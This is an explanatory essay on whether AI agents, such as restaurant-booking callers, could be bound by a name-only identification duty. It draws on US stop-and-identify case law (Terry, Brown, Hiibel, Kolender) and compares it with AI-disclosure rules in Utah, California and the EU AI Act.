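# Identification duties for AI agents: can a name-only rule triggered by suspicion work, and how precisely must "identify" be defined?

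## Police identification duties and AI agents: the basic terms

An identification duty is a legal rule that requires people to say who they are when someone entitled to ask does so. In many US states, police may ask this of a person they reasonably suspect of a crime, and the narrowest of these laws require only a name. AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks for someone by acting on other systems or dealing with other people. Could these agents, or the people behind them, have an equally limited duty?

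Suppose a caller phones a restaurant on a Friday afternoon to book a table for six at eight o'clock. The caller's replies sound a little too even, and staff have already taken three calls that day in the same voice, each for a large table at the busiest hour. The manager suspects the caller is a machine and asks who is calling.

Consumers can already use products that run such errands. Meta's Muse, a personal AI agent that became available to British adults on 24 November 2026, makes restaurant reservations, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026). Blake (2026), in *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait*, cited a Google support document saying that Google's Gemini assistant can phone businesses to check their hours, ask whether a product is available and get quotes. Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also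 call businesses for you in Gemini* describes the feature as descended from Duplex, the company's earlier system for automated calls. Business Quarter also reports that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has confirmed that existing consumer law covers personal agents, and that it expects the companies supplying them to explain the agents' limits and let customers control how much the agents do alone. Companies owe these duties chiefly to the person using the agent, not to the restaurant it calls.

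A small duty would require the caller to give a truthful name when the restaurant has a reason to ask. The caller would not have to announce itself at the start of every call, show a document, explain what the dinner is for or register with an authority beforehand. This is attractive because most calls would go on exactly as they do now. But "caller", "name" and "reason" have fairly settled meanings when a police officer stops a man in the street, and much less settled ones when the caller is software.

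### The police stop

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Before 1968, a seizure generally needed probable cause, the level of evidence that justifies an arrest. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed brief stops based on less evidence.

On the afternoon of 31 October 1963, Martin McFadden, who had been a Cleveland detective for 35 years, noticed two men he had never seen before. They took turns walking past the same shop window, looking in and coming back to confer, about a dozen times in all. A third man joined them briefly and left. McFadden suspected they were preparing a robbery, so he followed them, told them he was a police officer and asked for their names. When the men "mumbled something", McFadden spun one of them, John Terry, around, patted down the outside of his clothes and felt a pistol.

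In Terry v. Ohio, the trial court thought that finding probable cause "would be stretching the facts beyond reasonable comprehension". The Supreme Court still upheld Terry's conviction for carrying a concealed weapon. It asked whether the officer had grounds to interfere when he began, and whether what he did next stayed reasonably related in scope to those grounds. The grounds need only amount to reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts that the officer can state.

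McFadden's testimony shows the difference between a hunch and reasonable suspicion. He said at first that the men "didn't look right to me at the time", which is a hunch. But he could also describe to a judge their dozen trips past the window, and the Court accepted that acts "each of them perhaps innocent in itself" could together warrant a closer look. An uncorroborated anonymous tip will not support a stop, as Justia's *Detention Short of Arrest* notes. Reasonable suspicion permits only the stop and, where the officer has reason to fear a weapon, a pat-down. A full arrest still requires probable cause, and LibreTexts' casebook chapter *Stop and Frisk* organises its account of *Terry* around this distinction.

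The restaurant manager's position looks similar up to a point. An oddly even voice is about as weak a ground for suspicion as McFadden's "didn't look right". Four large bookings for the peak hour, made in the same voice on one afternoon, are facts the manager could write down. But McFadden suspected a robbery, and phoning a restaurant by machine is not in itself a crime, so a rule that borrows the word "suspicion" has to specify what must be suspected.

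*Terry* settled what an officer may do to a suspect, but it did not oblige anyone to answer the officer's questions. Police may ask almost anyone for a name, since a question alone does not ordinarily amount to a seizure, but compelling an answer requires a separate law. In *Hiibel v. Sixth Judicial District Court of Nevada* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a state to punish a suspect who withholds a name during a lawful stop. The Court traced the duty to the state's statute, because the Fourth Amendment limits the government and imposes no duties on citizens.

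Restaurants are just as free to ask who is calling, and they need no statute to hang up if they don't get an answer. That is probably enough for many calls. A legal duty to identify has to be justified by cases where hanging up isn't enough, such as when the caller is a genuine customer whose business the restaurant wants, or when a party of six has already failed to show up and the manager wants to know whom to complain to.

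### The five parts of an identification duty

The drafter of any identification duty has to settle five matters. A court or an enforcement official will eventually settle any that the drafter leaves open. The table compares the police version with the choices that the restaurant call presents.

| Part of the duty | Police stop | Restaurant call |
|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | The suspect whom the officer has stopped | The software, the business that runs it, or the customer who wants the table |
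| Who may ask | A police officer | Whoever picks up the phone, or only a public authority |
| What triggers the duty | Reasonable suspicion of a crime | Suspicion that the caller is a machine, suspicion that the booking is false, or simply the question |
| What counts as an answer | In the narrowest statutes, a name | "I am an AI", a product name, a company name or a customer's name |
| What follows a refusal | Anything from no penalty to a criminal charge, depending on the state | A lost booking, a fine for some business, or nothing |

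The choices depend on one another. A rule that lets only a regulator ask can have a loose trigger, because there are few regulators and they answer to courts and legislatures. If every restaurant, shop and stranger may ask, the trigger is the main thing that protects the person behind the agent from constant questioning. A heavy penalty also requires a more precise definition of the answer, because a business facing a large fine needs to know beforehand what will satisfy the rule.

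Someone also has to be able to check whether the suspicion was justified. After a police stop, a judge can review the officer's reasons and exclude evidence if the stop was unjustified. The U.S. Supreme Court admitted in *Terry* that excluding evidence does not deter officers who never meant to prosecute, and it mentioned the "wholesale harassment" of which minority groups complained. No judge would ordinarily review a restaurant manager's reasons for asking for identification. A rule for private businesses that copies the words "reasonable suspicion" would therefore lack the procedure that enforces that standard for police.

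### The people behind an agent

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more directly it acts in the world, towards long-range goals, with little human intervention or instruction about how to proceed. An image classifier has very little, and a recorded message that reminds patients of a dental appointment has hardly more. Software that can arrange an 8:15 appointment when 8:00 is full has enough to count as an agent in this report. The paper's example of a more capable agent was one that could plan and book a holiday or send an email for its user. Products like Muse and Gemini now do such tasks for the general public.

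Several parties can have a role in placing one call. Suppose a firm called Harbour Travel offers its clients a concierge service, which uses a telephone agent that a software company builds and sells. A client, Ruth Adeyemi, asks the service to book a table for six, and the agent phones the restaurant.

The software company is the *provider*, the business that builds the agent and puts it on the market. Harbour Travel is the *operator*, the business that runs this particular agent. Adeyemi is the *principal*, the person the agent acts for. The restaurant is the *counterparty*, the party the agent deals with.

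These labels vary from text to text, so borrowing a clause is risky. Chan and colleagues write of developers, deployers and users, and use "provider" mostly for companies that supply computing power or maintain an outside tool or service, such as a flight-booking site. The European Union's AI Act also calls the business that runs a system its deployer, but uses "operator" as an umbrella term that also covers providers, importers and distributors. A duty on "the operator" would therefore bind only Harbour Travel in one document and several companies in the supply chain in another.

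One party can also hold more than one role. When a diner books through Muse, Meta is both provider and operator. If Harbour Travel's agent books the firm's own staff dinner, the firm is both operator and principal. Chan and colleagues point out that people can also download an agent and run it on their own hardware. A diner who does this is both operator and principal, and no company in between sees the call or could be asked about it later. Agents can also start other agents to do part of a job, so the agent on the phone may not be the one that took Adeyemi's instructions.

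### Two kinds of disclosure

When a human suspect gives his name, it identifies both the speaker and the person who will answer for the speaker's conduct, because they are the same person. When an AI agent speaks, they are different, so the manager's question, "Who is calling?", has several truthful answers, which serve different purposes.

"This is an automated assistant" is an *AI-nature disclosure*, a statement that the caller is an AI. "This is Harbour Travel" is an *operator disclosure*, a statement of which business runs the agent. Either can be given without the other. A human clerk at Harbour Travel would give the second but have no reason to give the first, and an agent can disclose that it is an AI without naming anybody. The answer restaurants are most used to hearing, "Adeyemi, for six", names the principal and is neither kind of disclosure. The manager could write it in the book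 without knowing that the caller was a machine or who ran it.

Chan and colleagues make much the same distinction for agent identifiers, which are markers that could accompany an agent's messages or transactions. An identifier may show only that some agent took part, or it may point to a particular agent and, through it, to the user, developer and deployer. They connect the first kind with rules requiring bots to disclose that they are bots, and the second with accountability after something goes wrong.

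The difference matters in practice to the restaurant. A manager who knows that the caller is an AI might read out the cancellation terms twice or ask for a deposit. If the manager also knows that the AI is Harbour Travel's, the manager knows where to send the bill if nobody shows up.

The disclosures also differ in how much they reveal about the people behind the agent. An agent that admits to being an AI reveals almost nothing about anyone. Giving a name reveals more, and Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over everyday activities, information about an agent may amount to information about its user. If a rule let any business demand the principal's name, many strangers could learn where Ruth Adeyemi eats.

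### How a loosely worded duty fails

A statute that said only that an AI agent "shall identify itself on request" would not specify which disclosure it requires, and it could fail in either of two ways.

A court may strike down the imagined statute under the US doctrine of void for vagueness, which invalidates a law that is too unclear to guide the people it binds or to restrain the officials who enforce it. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court relied on this doctrine to strike down California's requirement that suspects produce "credible and reliable" identification. Harbour Travel's lawyers could not tell from the statute whether the agent must give its product name, the firm's name or Adeyemi's, and an official who disliked the firm could find fault with whichever name the agent gave.

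Alternatively, the statute may survive, but agents may obey it with uninformative answers. "I'm Ava, a virtual assistant calling for a client" is a truthful response to the question, but it doesn't help the manager identify anyone. The men in *Terry* also responded to McFadden without identifying themselves.

A name is useful to the police when it connects a person to other information. As the U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Hiibel*, it may show that a suspect is wanted elsewhere or has a record of violence, and it may help to clear him. An agent's name, such as "Ava", provides no such information unless somebody has linked it to a record, and a thousand unrelated agents could use the same name. Under an arrangement described by Chan and colleagues, a regulator that receives reports of a scam could match the identifier on the transactions to a file on the agent, then ask the deployer to investigate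 or shut the agent down. A rule that only tells an agent to "identify itself" does not require such an identifier or file, and an operator who wants to stay hard to find has no reason to provide them voluntarily.

An empty statute is probably harder to recognise as a failure than a vague one, because companies comply with it at high rates and don't complain, whereas a vague statute attracts a lawsuit. The obvious fix is to require "meaningful" or "sufficient" identification, but that moves the statute back towards the kind of wording that failed in *Kolender*.

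## How the US rule works: a name, on reasonable suspicion

Nevada's stop-and-identify statute doesn't define "identify" either. The U.S. Supreme Court still upheld it, five to four, in *Hiibel v. Sixth Judicial District Court of Nevada, Humboldt County* (2004). The man who challenged the statute never argued that its wording was too vague, and Nevada's highest court had already read "identify" to mean stating one's name. The justices disagreed about whether a state may punish someone at all for refusing to give a name, and whether such a limited duty would later expand.

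### The arrest on Grass Valley Road

One afternoon a caller told the sheriff's department in Humboldt County, Nevada, that a man had attacked a woman in a red and silver truck on Grass Valley Road. Deputy Lee Dove drove out and found the truck at the side of the road, with a man standing by it and a young woman inside. Skid marks in the gravel suggested the truck had stopped suddenly. The man appeared drunk.

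Dove said he was investigating a report of a fight and asked if the man had any identification on him. The man refused to show any, asked why Dove wanted it and insisted he had done nothing wrong. After several minutes, he put his hands behind his back and told Dove to take him to jail. Dove asked for identification eleven times, warned the man that he would arrest him, and then arrested him.

Prosecutors needed two Nevada statutes to convict the man, Larry Dudley Hiibel. The stop-and-identify statute lets an officer detain a person when the circumstances reasonably indicate a crime, but "only to ascertain his identity and the suspicious circumstances surrounding his presence abroad". The person "shall identify himself, but may not be compelled to answer any other inquiry". That statute sets no penalty, so prosecutors charged Hiibel under another, which makes it a crime to wilfully resist,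 delay or obstruct a public officer. A local court found that his refusal had obstructed Dove and fined him $250.

Dove asked Hiibel for more than the law required. The Supreme Court took "any identification" to mean a driver's licence or some other written document. But on the Nevada court's reading, a suspect need only disclose his name, and the Supreme Court assumed that he could choose whether to say it or communicate it in some other way. Hiibel could apparently have met his duty by saying "Larry Hiibel", but the opinion doesn't record that anyone told him so. An official who asks for the wrong thing can easily make a small duty confusing. The same could happen to an AI agent if a restaurant demanded its customer's passport number when the law required only a company name.

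### Why the Court allowed a penalty

Hiibel argued first that the arrest violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable seizures. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, weighed the intrusion on Hiibel against the government's interest in an answer. Nobody disputed that Dove had reasonable suspicion for the stop. Kennedy wrote that a request for a name relates directly to the purpose of such a stop, and that the Nevada statute didn't change the stop's length or location. He added that the threat of punishment helped ensure that the request did not become "a legal nullity".

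Hiibel reasonably replied that the statute let police get around probable cause. An officer with too little evidence for an arrest could stop a man, ask for his name and arrest him for not giving it. Kennedy answered that an officer may not arrest someone for failing to identify himself unless the request is reasonably related to the circumstances that justified the stop. He compared this limit to an earlier case in which the Court had suggested that police might take fingerprints during a stop if they had reason to think the prints would connect the suspect with the crime or rule him out. Kennedy considered Dove's request "a commonsense inquiry", not an attempt to get an arrest from a stop that had produced too little evidence for one.

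This limit probably rules out very few requests. A suspect's name is relevant to almost any investigation, so asking for it will nearly always be related to the stop. The limit would bar an officer from asking if he had already concluded that no crime had taken place. A person's protection therefore depends mostly on the requirement that the officer have reasonable suspicion before asking.

### A demand without suspicion

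Twenty-five years earlier, the Court had considered a stop made without reasonable suspicion. On the afternoon of 9 December 1977, two El Paso police officers saw two men walking away from each other in an alley. The officers believed that the men had been together, or had been about to meet until the patrol car appeared. They stopped one of the men, Brown, and asked him to identify himself and explain what he was doing. Brown refused and angrily told them they had no right to stop him. One officer frisked him and found nothing.

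When Brown still wouldn't give his name, the officers arrested him under a Texas statute that made it a crime to withhold one's name and address from an officer who had "lawfully stopped" them. He identified himself on the way to jail but was still charged. A municipal court fined him $20. He asked for a new trial in the county court, which fined him $45.

In *Brown v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed Brown's conviction. One of the officers testified that the scene "looked suspicious" and that they had never seen Brown in the neighbourhood before. Drug dealing was common there, but the officers did not claim to suspect Brown of anything specific, and the officer conceded that he had stopped Brown only to find out who he was. Detective McFadden had never seen his suspects before either in *Terry*, but he could describe what they did, while the officer in *Brown* could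 not point to anything that distinguished Brown from anyone else walking there.

The Texas statute had the right trigger, because it applied only to people an officer had lawfully stopped. Brown could not benefit from that limit in the alley, and had to wait eighteen months for a court willing to examine the officers' reasons for stopping him. Texas allowed no further appeal within the state unless the fine exceeded $100, so Brown's conviction, which carried a $45 fine, went directly from a county court to the US Supreme Court.

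Under *Brown*, officers may also stop people without individual suspicion if they follow a plan with "explicit, neutral limitations on the conduct of individual officers", so that officers on the street do not choose whom to stop. Texas did not claim to have such a plan. A law requiring every automated caller to name the business behind it would work on a similar principle, because the person who answers the phone would not choose which callers must identify themselves and so could not abuse that choice.

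*Brown* left open whether a state could punish silence during a lawful stop. The county judge who convicted Brown had pressed the prosecutor on this point, asking why it should be a crime not to answer, and the Supreme Court printed the exchange as an appendix. The prosecutor replied that a refusal "tends to disrupt". When the judge asked what it disrupted, the prosecutor could offer only society's goal of keeping its citizens secure.

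### What a name tells the police

Kennedy's better answer in *Hiibel* was that a name can lead police to warrants and records of past violence, or help clear the suspect. In a suspected domestic assault, officers need to know whom they are dealing with to judge the danger to themselves and the possible victim.

None of these benefits comes from the name alone. A deputy who has never met Larry Hiibel learns nothing about warrants or violence from his name until the deputy or a dispatcher looks it up. Clearing a suspect also takes outside information. A different name might have helped clear the man by the truck if the caller on Grass Valley Road had named the attacker, but not if the caller had seen only a man and a truck.

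When the Nevada Supreme Court heard the case, it gave further examples, which the Alabama Supreme Court later quoted in support of its own ruling in *Michael Jerome Jennings v. Christopher Smith* (Sellers, 2026). Someone loitering outside a school might be a sex offender, someone outside a house might be under a restraining order, and a teenager might be out after a curfew for minors. In the first two examples, an officer would check the name against a register or a court file. In the curfew example, the officer needs an age, so a name helps only if it leads to a date of birth.

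Kennedy remarked that a person's identity is by definition unique. But people can share a name, so a search for a common one may return several people's records. This is probably one reason many states let police ask for an address or a date of birth as well.

A name-only duty can require little of the suspect because the government already keeps records under people's names, including warrants, police reports and driving licences. The restaurant manager in the earlier example has no such records, even for human customers. If the caller says "Harbour Travel", the manager can look for a company of that name and perhaps find a telephone number. A rule that required AI agents to give a name, without creating similar records, would give the manager little more than that.

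### When a name incriminates

Hiibel's second argument relied on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to compel anyone to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. The protection covers only statements that are compelled, incriminating and testimonial (asserting a fact or disclosing information). Kennedy accepted that stating one's name might be testimonial, but he rejected the argument because disclosing Hiibel's name posed no reasonable danger of incriminating him. As far as the majority could tell, Hiibel withheld his name only because he thought it "was none of the officer's business", and even at the Supreme Court he did not explain how prosecutors could have used it against him.

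Kennedy thought that giving a name would incriminate someone "only in unusual circumstances". He pointed out that even witnesses who plan to claim the Fifth Amendment privilege answer to their names when they take the stand. But he left open whether the privilege protects a suspect's silence if the suspect makes a substantial allegation that his name would have given police a link in the chain of evidence for a separate offence.

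This case could be an ordinary one. Suppose a judge had ordered Hiibel to stay away from the woman in the truck. His name, checked against the court's file, would have been strong evidence that he had broken the order. The Nevada Supreme Court also cited restraining orders as one reason for having the duty.

Justice John Paul Stevens based his dissent on this tension. He argued that the statute requires a name only from people the police already suspect of a crime. If the name could not help to incriminate them, "why else would an officer ask for it?" Either names help to prosecute people, in which case the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give them, or the statute is "a useless invasion of privacy". He noted that the Court had long protected statements that merely lead to incriminating evidence, and that an officer with access to police databases can learn a great deal from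 a name. Officer safety did not justify the requirement in his view, because *Terry* already allowed a pat-down for weapons.

FindLaw's *Can a state make it a crime to refuse to identify yourself* makes a related criticism of the majority. Kennedy defended the demand as reasonable under the Fourth Amendment by stressing how much police can learn from a name, which made it harder for him to treat the name as harmless under the Fifth.

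The two positions are not quite contradictory, because a demand for names can be useful across thousands of stops, partly by clearing people, without harming the particular man who objects. Hiibel's case was a poor test because he never claimed that his name would help incriminate him. Stevens's objection is much stronger for a suspect whose name would. To claim the protection that Kennedy left open, that suspect would have to say so to an officer at the roadside, which would give the officer a new reason to learn his name. The majority did not say how he could avoid this.

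ILRC's *Stop and Identify Statutes in the United States* (2018), a chart of state laws compiled for immigrants and their advocates, reproduces an Ohio statute that deals with a narrow version of the problem. Police in Ohio may require a date of birth, but a suspect may withhold it if age is an element of the suspected crime. An officer who suspects a young man of underage drinking therefore can't make him give his date of birth. The exception works because it covers one item of information and one kind of crime, and the officer can tell before asking whether both are involved. Nobody could write a similar exception for names, because the officer doesn't know beforehand what a name will reveal.

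### What comes after the name

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, objected to the majority's line on practical grounds. For a generation, the Court had said that police could ask a suspect a moderate number of questions, but that the suspect was "not obliged to respond". Breyer argued that this rule was easy to remember and that the majority had no evidence it had significantly interfered with police work. He asked whether a state that may compel an answer to "What's your name?" may also compel answers to "What's your license number?" and "Where do you live?", and how an officer in the middle of a stop could recognise the special case that Kennedy had left undecided.

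Kennedy's opinion answers only in part. He emphasises that the Nevada statute compels only a name, which settles the follow-up questions for Nevada. He doesn't say whether another state could require answers to them, and several states already had statutes authorising police to ask for much more.

Counts of states with stop-and-identify laws vary. The Supreme Court listed 21 in *Hiibel*, including Nevada. Gigafact (2026), a fact-checking outlet, counted 24 states without such laws in April 2026, which leaves 26 with them. Welty, in *Is North Carolina a Stop and Identify State Now?*, says "perhaps half the states" have them, depending on how one counts. New Mexico, for example, is on the Supreme Court's list, but ILRC records no stop-and-identify statute there, only a law against concealing one's identity to obstruct an officer. Maine has a duty to identify oneself, but it requires probable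 cause rather than the usual reasonable suspicion.

The duties also differ widely from state to state. The table gives eight examples, using the statutes as ILRC recorded them in February 2018.

| State | What police may ask for or require | What may follow a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | True full name, and no other answer | A misdemeanour charge, if the person knew from a warning that refusal was unlawful |
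| Nevada | Name, as the state's courts read "identify" | No penalty in the statute itself; Hiibel's prosecutors used the obstruction law |
| Ohio | Name, address or date of birth | A misdemeanour charge |
| Indiana | Name, address and date of birth, or a driver's licence if the person has it to hand | A misdemeanour charge |
| Colorado | Name, address, an explanation and identification "if available", but never a Social Security number | No penalty in the statute itself |
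| Delaware | Name, address, business and destination | Up to two hours' detention, which does not count as an arrest |
| Georgia | Identification and an explanation | The refusal may help to prove a separate loitering offence |
| Vermont | "Satisfactory" identification | An appearance before a judge and possible contempt proceedings |

Of these eight, only Arizona and Nevada have a true name-only duty. Arizona's is clearer because it specifies a "true full name" and makes the officer's warning part of the offence. Dove's eleven requests for identification would probably not have been enough under Arizona's wording unless he had also told Hiibel that withholding his name was unlawful.

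The trigger varies as well. Indiana's duty applies when police stop someone for an infraction or a breach of a local ordinance. Ohio's also covers witnesses to certain serious felonies, who are not suspects themselves. A few statutes limit what happens during or after the encounter. Nevada caps the detention at 60 minutes and confines it to the immediate area. New York forbids police in cities of a million or more to enter a person's name in an electronic database if they stop and release him without further legal action. This rule addresses Stevens's worry after police have learned the name, since they are less likely to link one stop to the next if they may not store the name in this way.

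A person can be punished for staying silent even if the stop-and-identify statute has no penalty, as Hiibel was. A conviction may not even require such a statute. North Carolina has never adopted one, but Welty describes a 2022 decision in which the state's Court of Appeals upheld a man's conviction for obstructing officers at a petrol station. He had handed them a printed card with his name on it, and the court faulted him for not providing "verifiable identification". The card would apparently have been a valid answer in Nevada.

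Breyer's prediction has proved fairly accurate. Utah's statute covers a name, an address and an explanation in ILRC's 2018 text, and the version Welty quoted after the 2022 decision adds a date of birth. Police1's *New Ohio law requires drivers, passengers to identify themselves during traffic stops* (July 2026) reported a further expansion in Ohio, where drivers and passengers now commit a misdemeanour if they refuse to give a name, address or date of birth to an officer who reasonably suspects them of breaking the state's motor vehicle laws. Ohio's earlier statute required suspicion of a criminal offence, or suspicion that the person had witnessed a serious one.

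The most important recent ruling came from Alabama, whose statute lets police demand a name, an address and an explanation. On 22 May 2022, officers in the town of Childersburg answered a call about an unfamiliar car and a "younger black male" at a house whose owners were away. They found Michael Jennings watering the flowers. He said he was Pastor Jennings, lived across the street and was looking after the house. He would not show identification, so they arrested him for obstruction. After the charge was dropped, he sued, and a federal judge asked the Alabama Supreme Court whether the statute prohibited officers from demanding a physical document after an "incomplete or unsatisfactory" spoken answer.

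In March 2026 the court answered that it did not. Sellers reasoned that *Hiibel* had left open whether police could ask for more than a name, and that the suspect "bears the burden to completely identify himself or herself". Alabama Public Radio (2026) reported the decision as 6–3, but the three dissenters agreed that the statute does not prohibit such a demand when a suspect's answer is inadequate. They objected that the court should have declined to answer the federal judge's question.

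Reason's *Alabama Supreme Court to Cops* (2026) warned that the ruling seems to imply a general duty to carry identification. One of the justices in the majority read it more narrowly, as not deciding what happens when a suspect answers all three questions completely. Even on that reading, a person with no document is in a weak position if an officer finds the answer incomplete. Jennings had given his surname and occupation and said he lived across the street, so an officer could still have checked who he was by looking for the house.

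## Laws and bills that require AI systems to identify themselves

Legislators have also begun to require AI systems to identify themselves, usually to protect consumers who might mistake a chatbot for a person. Utah's main duty applies only after somebody asks, much as a person stopped by police identifies themselves when questioned. The European Union's duty applies at the start of an interaction, whether or not anyone asks. Several bills in the U.S. Congress combine the two approaches. Almost all of these rules require disclosure that the system is an AI but let the people behind it stay unnamed.

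### Utah: an honest answer to a clear question

The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter of the state code, places a disclosure duty on any "supplier", which in Utah's consumer law broadly means a business that deals with consumers. If a supplier uses generative AI to interact with someone in connection with a consumer transaction, and that person asks whether AI is involved, the supplier must disclose that the person is interacting with AI and not a human.

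The consumer must make a "clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether the other party is a human or an AI. "Are you a real person?" would surely qualify. "Who is calling?" probably would not, because people ask human callers the same thing and expect a name. "You sound like a robot" is harder to classify, since it expresses a suspicion without requesting anything. A consumer needs no grounds for suspicion to be entitled to an answer, but even one with excellent grounds may not get an answer if he words the question badly.

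The duty covers only systems that are trained on data, simulate human conversation with a consumer and produce unscripted output with little or no human oversight. It does not cover a recorded telephone menu. It probably does not cover the call to the restaurant in the earlier example either, because the statute protects consumers from businesses that use AI, and Harbour Travel's agent was calling a business on a consumer's behalf. If Ruth Adeyemi phoned a Utah restaurant herself and its AI answered, she could ask whether she was talking to a person, and the restaurant would have to tell her.

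Utah has a stricter rule for people in occupations that require a state licence or certification. They must prominently disclose their use of generative AI in "high-risk" interactions, even if nobody asks. An interaction is high-risk if it involves collecting sensitive information, such as health, financial or biometric data, or giving personalised advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant personal decision. They must make the disclosure at the start of a spoken interaction and before a written one starts. A licensed therapist who uses a chatbot to collect new patients' medical histories would have to tell patients that they are dealing with generative AI before the first message.

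The statute's safe harbour lets suppliers and professionals avoid arguments about what counts as a clear question or a high-risk interaction. The state may not take enforcement action over a missing disclosure if the AI itself clearly and conspicuously discloses, at the outset and throughout the interaction, that it is generative AI, is not human or is an AI assistant. For a large company, this is probably easier than making sure that its system recognises every way a customer might ask whether it is an AI. Companies may therefore disclose routinely, even though legislators wrote the duty to apply when a customer asks.

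Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a violator up to $2,500 for each violation. It can also sue, and a court may impose a fine of up to the same amount and order the violator to give up money made from the violation. Breaking such an order can bring a further fine of up to $5,000 per violation. A business can't defend itself against other consumer-protection charges by arguing that the AI made the offending statement.

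The current wording comes from the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), which repealed a section enacted a year earlier. The 2024 section already required disclosure when someone asked and carried a $2,500 fine, but it did not specify how clear the question had to be and had no safe harbour. It also required licensed professionals to disclose any use of generative AI in their services, however trivial the exchange. The 2025 amendments narrowed both duties. Utah has since renumbered the disclosure section but kept its wording.

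The amendments suggest that "if asked" was too vague for a duty backed by a fine, even though the required answer is simple. "Clear and unambiguous" still leaves borderline cases, but it puts the risk of an unclear question on the consumer. The safe harbour lets a business comply without judging consumers' questions.

### California: a rule against intentional deception

California passed its BOT Act in 2018, and the law took effect in July 2019. As enacted, it prohibits using a bot to interact online with someone in California with the intent to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The prohibition applies only if the bot's user also intends to deceive the person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. A user who clearly discloses that it is a bot is not liable.

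Under this wording, the intention of the person using the bot triggers the duty, even if nobody asks the bot anything or suspects it of being one. An official who enforces the act has to prove that intention, which is usually harder than proving that a customer asked a question and got a false answer. The act as passed sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement depends on other laws. It covers online communication, so it probably wouldn't apply to an ordinary phone call to a restaurant.

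### The EU's duty to disclose at first contact

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are informed that they are dealing with an AI system. It requires no other disclosure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets the article but are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

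In the restaurant example, the duty would fall on the software company that built the agent. Harbour Travel, which runs the agent, would have no duty under this article. If Harbour Travel modified the system, for example by training it on new data, and put it into service under its own name, it would become a provider too.

People must receive the information no later than their first interaction with the system. For phone calls, the European Commission expects a spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A distinctive tone can support that statement but can't replace it. The Commission also considers it insufficient to bury a notice in terms and conditions, to say generally that a website's services use AI, or to refer generically to an "assistant". The earlier example, "I'm Ava, a virtual assistant calling for a client", would probably fail because it doesn't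 mention AI.

One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission recommends reminders in riskier settings such as financial advice or conversations with children. The system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks about its nature or the origin of the interaction. This defines the triggering question more loosely than Utah's law does, so a provider would be unwise to withhold disclosure because a customer phrased the question awkwardly.

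The Commission adds that the system must disclose its nature when the conversation suggests that the other person is likely to be misled or confused. If the restaurant manager started asking the caller about its weekend plans, the agent should say that it is an AI, even if nobody had asked. Like reasonable suspicion, this trigger depends on evidence, but here the evidence is that the person does not suspect a machine.

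The article's main exception is similar. A provider need not arrange a disclosure if the AI's nature would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission would limit this to cases where an average member of the likely audience has almost no doubt. It would not allow the exception for a system open to the general public if its nature might be less obvious to vulnerable people, such as children. A voice that sounds "a little too even" would fall well short of that standard. But in principle, stronger signs that a caller is a machine weaken the EU duty, whereas stronger signs of crime give a police officer more power to ask questions.

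A second exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. The Commission's examples include an undercover AI agent. The exception does not cover systems that the public can use to report crimes, so a police force's AI telephone line for crime reports must still tell callers that it is an AI.

The duty applies to interactions with people, so the European Commission excludes background exchanges between AI systems whose output is not meant to reach a person. If the restaurant had its own AI answering the telephone, Harbour Travel's agent might complete the booking without speaking to a person, and the agent's provider could not have known this when it designed the product. The Commission therefore expects such agents to disclose that they are AI in every situation where they are reasonably likely to meet a person. The duty also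 covers agents that work through other agents, if one of those others speaks to people directly.

A breach of Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Member state authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to believe that a provider has broken the rule may complain to them. The manager who suspects that the caller is an undisclosed AI could therefore report the call but could not impose a penalty.

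### Whether the Commission can ask for the principal's name

According to the European Commission's guidelines, an AI agent has to disclose both that it is an AI and "the person on whose behalf" it acts. The Commission's reason is that it should be clear who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for the consequences. The natural reading is that the agent must give its principal's name. But when the agent phones the restaurant, it is acting for Harbour Travel in one sense and for Adeyemi in another, and the guidelines don't specify which name would be enough.

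Two law firms, Conventus Law and William Fry, thought the draft guidelines extended the duty from situations where an agent would certainly meet a person to those where contact was reasonably foreseeable. The final version applies where contact is reasonably likely, which is probably a little narrower. Conventus Law pointed out that the AI Act does not use the word "agent", and that the Commission had considered adding rules on agents through a package of amendments but decided against it. William Fry described the guidelines as filling a gap in the Act.

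This broader threshold is fairly easy to defend. Article 50(1) regulates how providers design agents, and they must do that before knowing who will answer the phone. If the duty applied only where human contact was certain, providers of general-purpose agents could escape it by pointing out that some calls reach machines.

The demand for a principal's name is harder to justify. The article requires that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, and that information does not include Ruth Adeyemi's name. The guidelines' passage on the content of the notice mentions only the artificial, non-human nature of the other party. A defender of the Commission could reply that Article 50 aims to reduce impersonation, deception and fraud, and that an agent can admit to being an AI while misleading people about whom it represents. That danger is real, but it is a better reason to amend the Act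 than to read a second disclosure into the existing text.

The naming requirement therefore probably goes beyond the article. A provider fined solely because its agent had not named a principal would have a strong argument in court, but few providers may want to test it. Greenberg Traurig advises that the Commission's guidelines matter considerably in practice even though they are non-binding. DLA Piper (2026) and Stephenson Harwood both say that agents "must" disclose whom they act for. Cautious companies that follow this advice will build in the disclosure, so many agents may end up naming their principals even though no legislature has voted for such a duty.

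### The AI AGENT Act: registration before access

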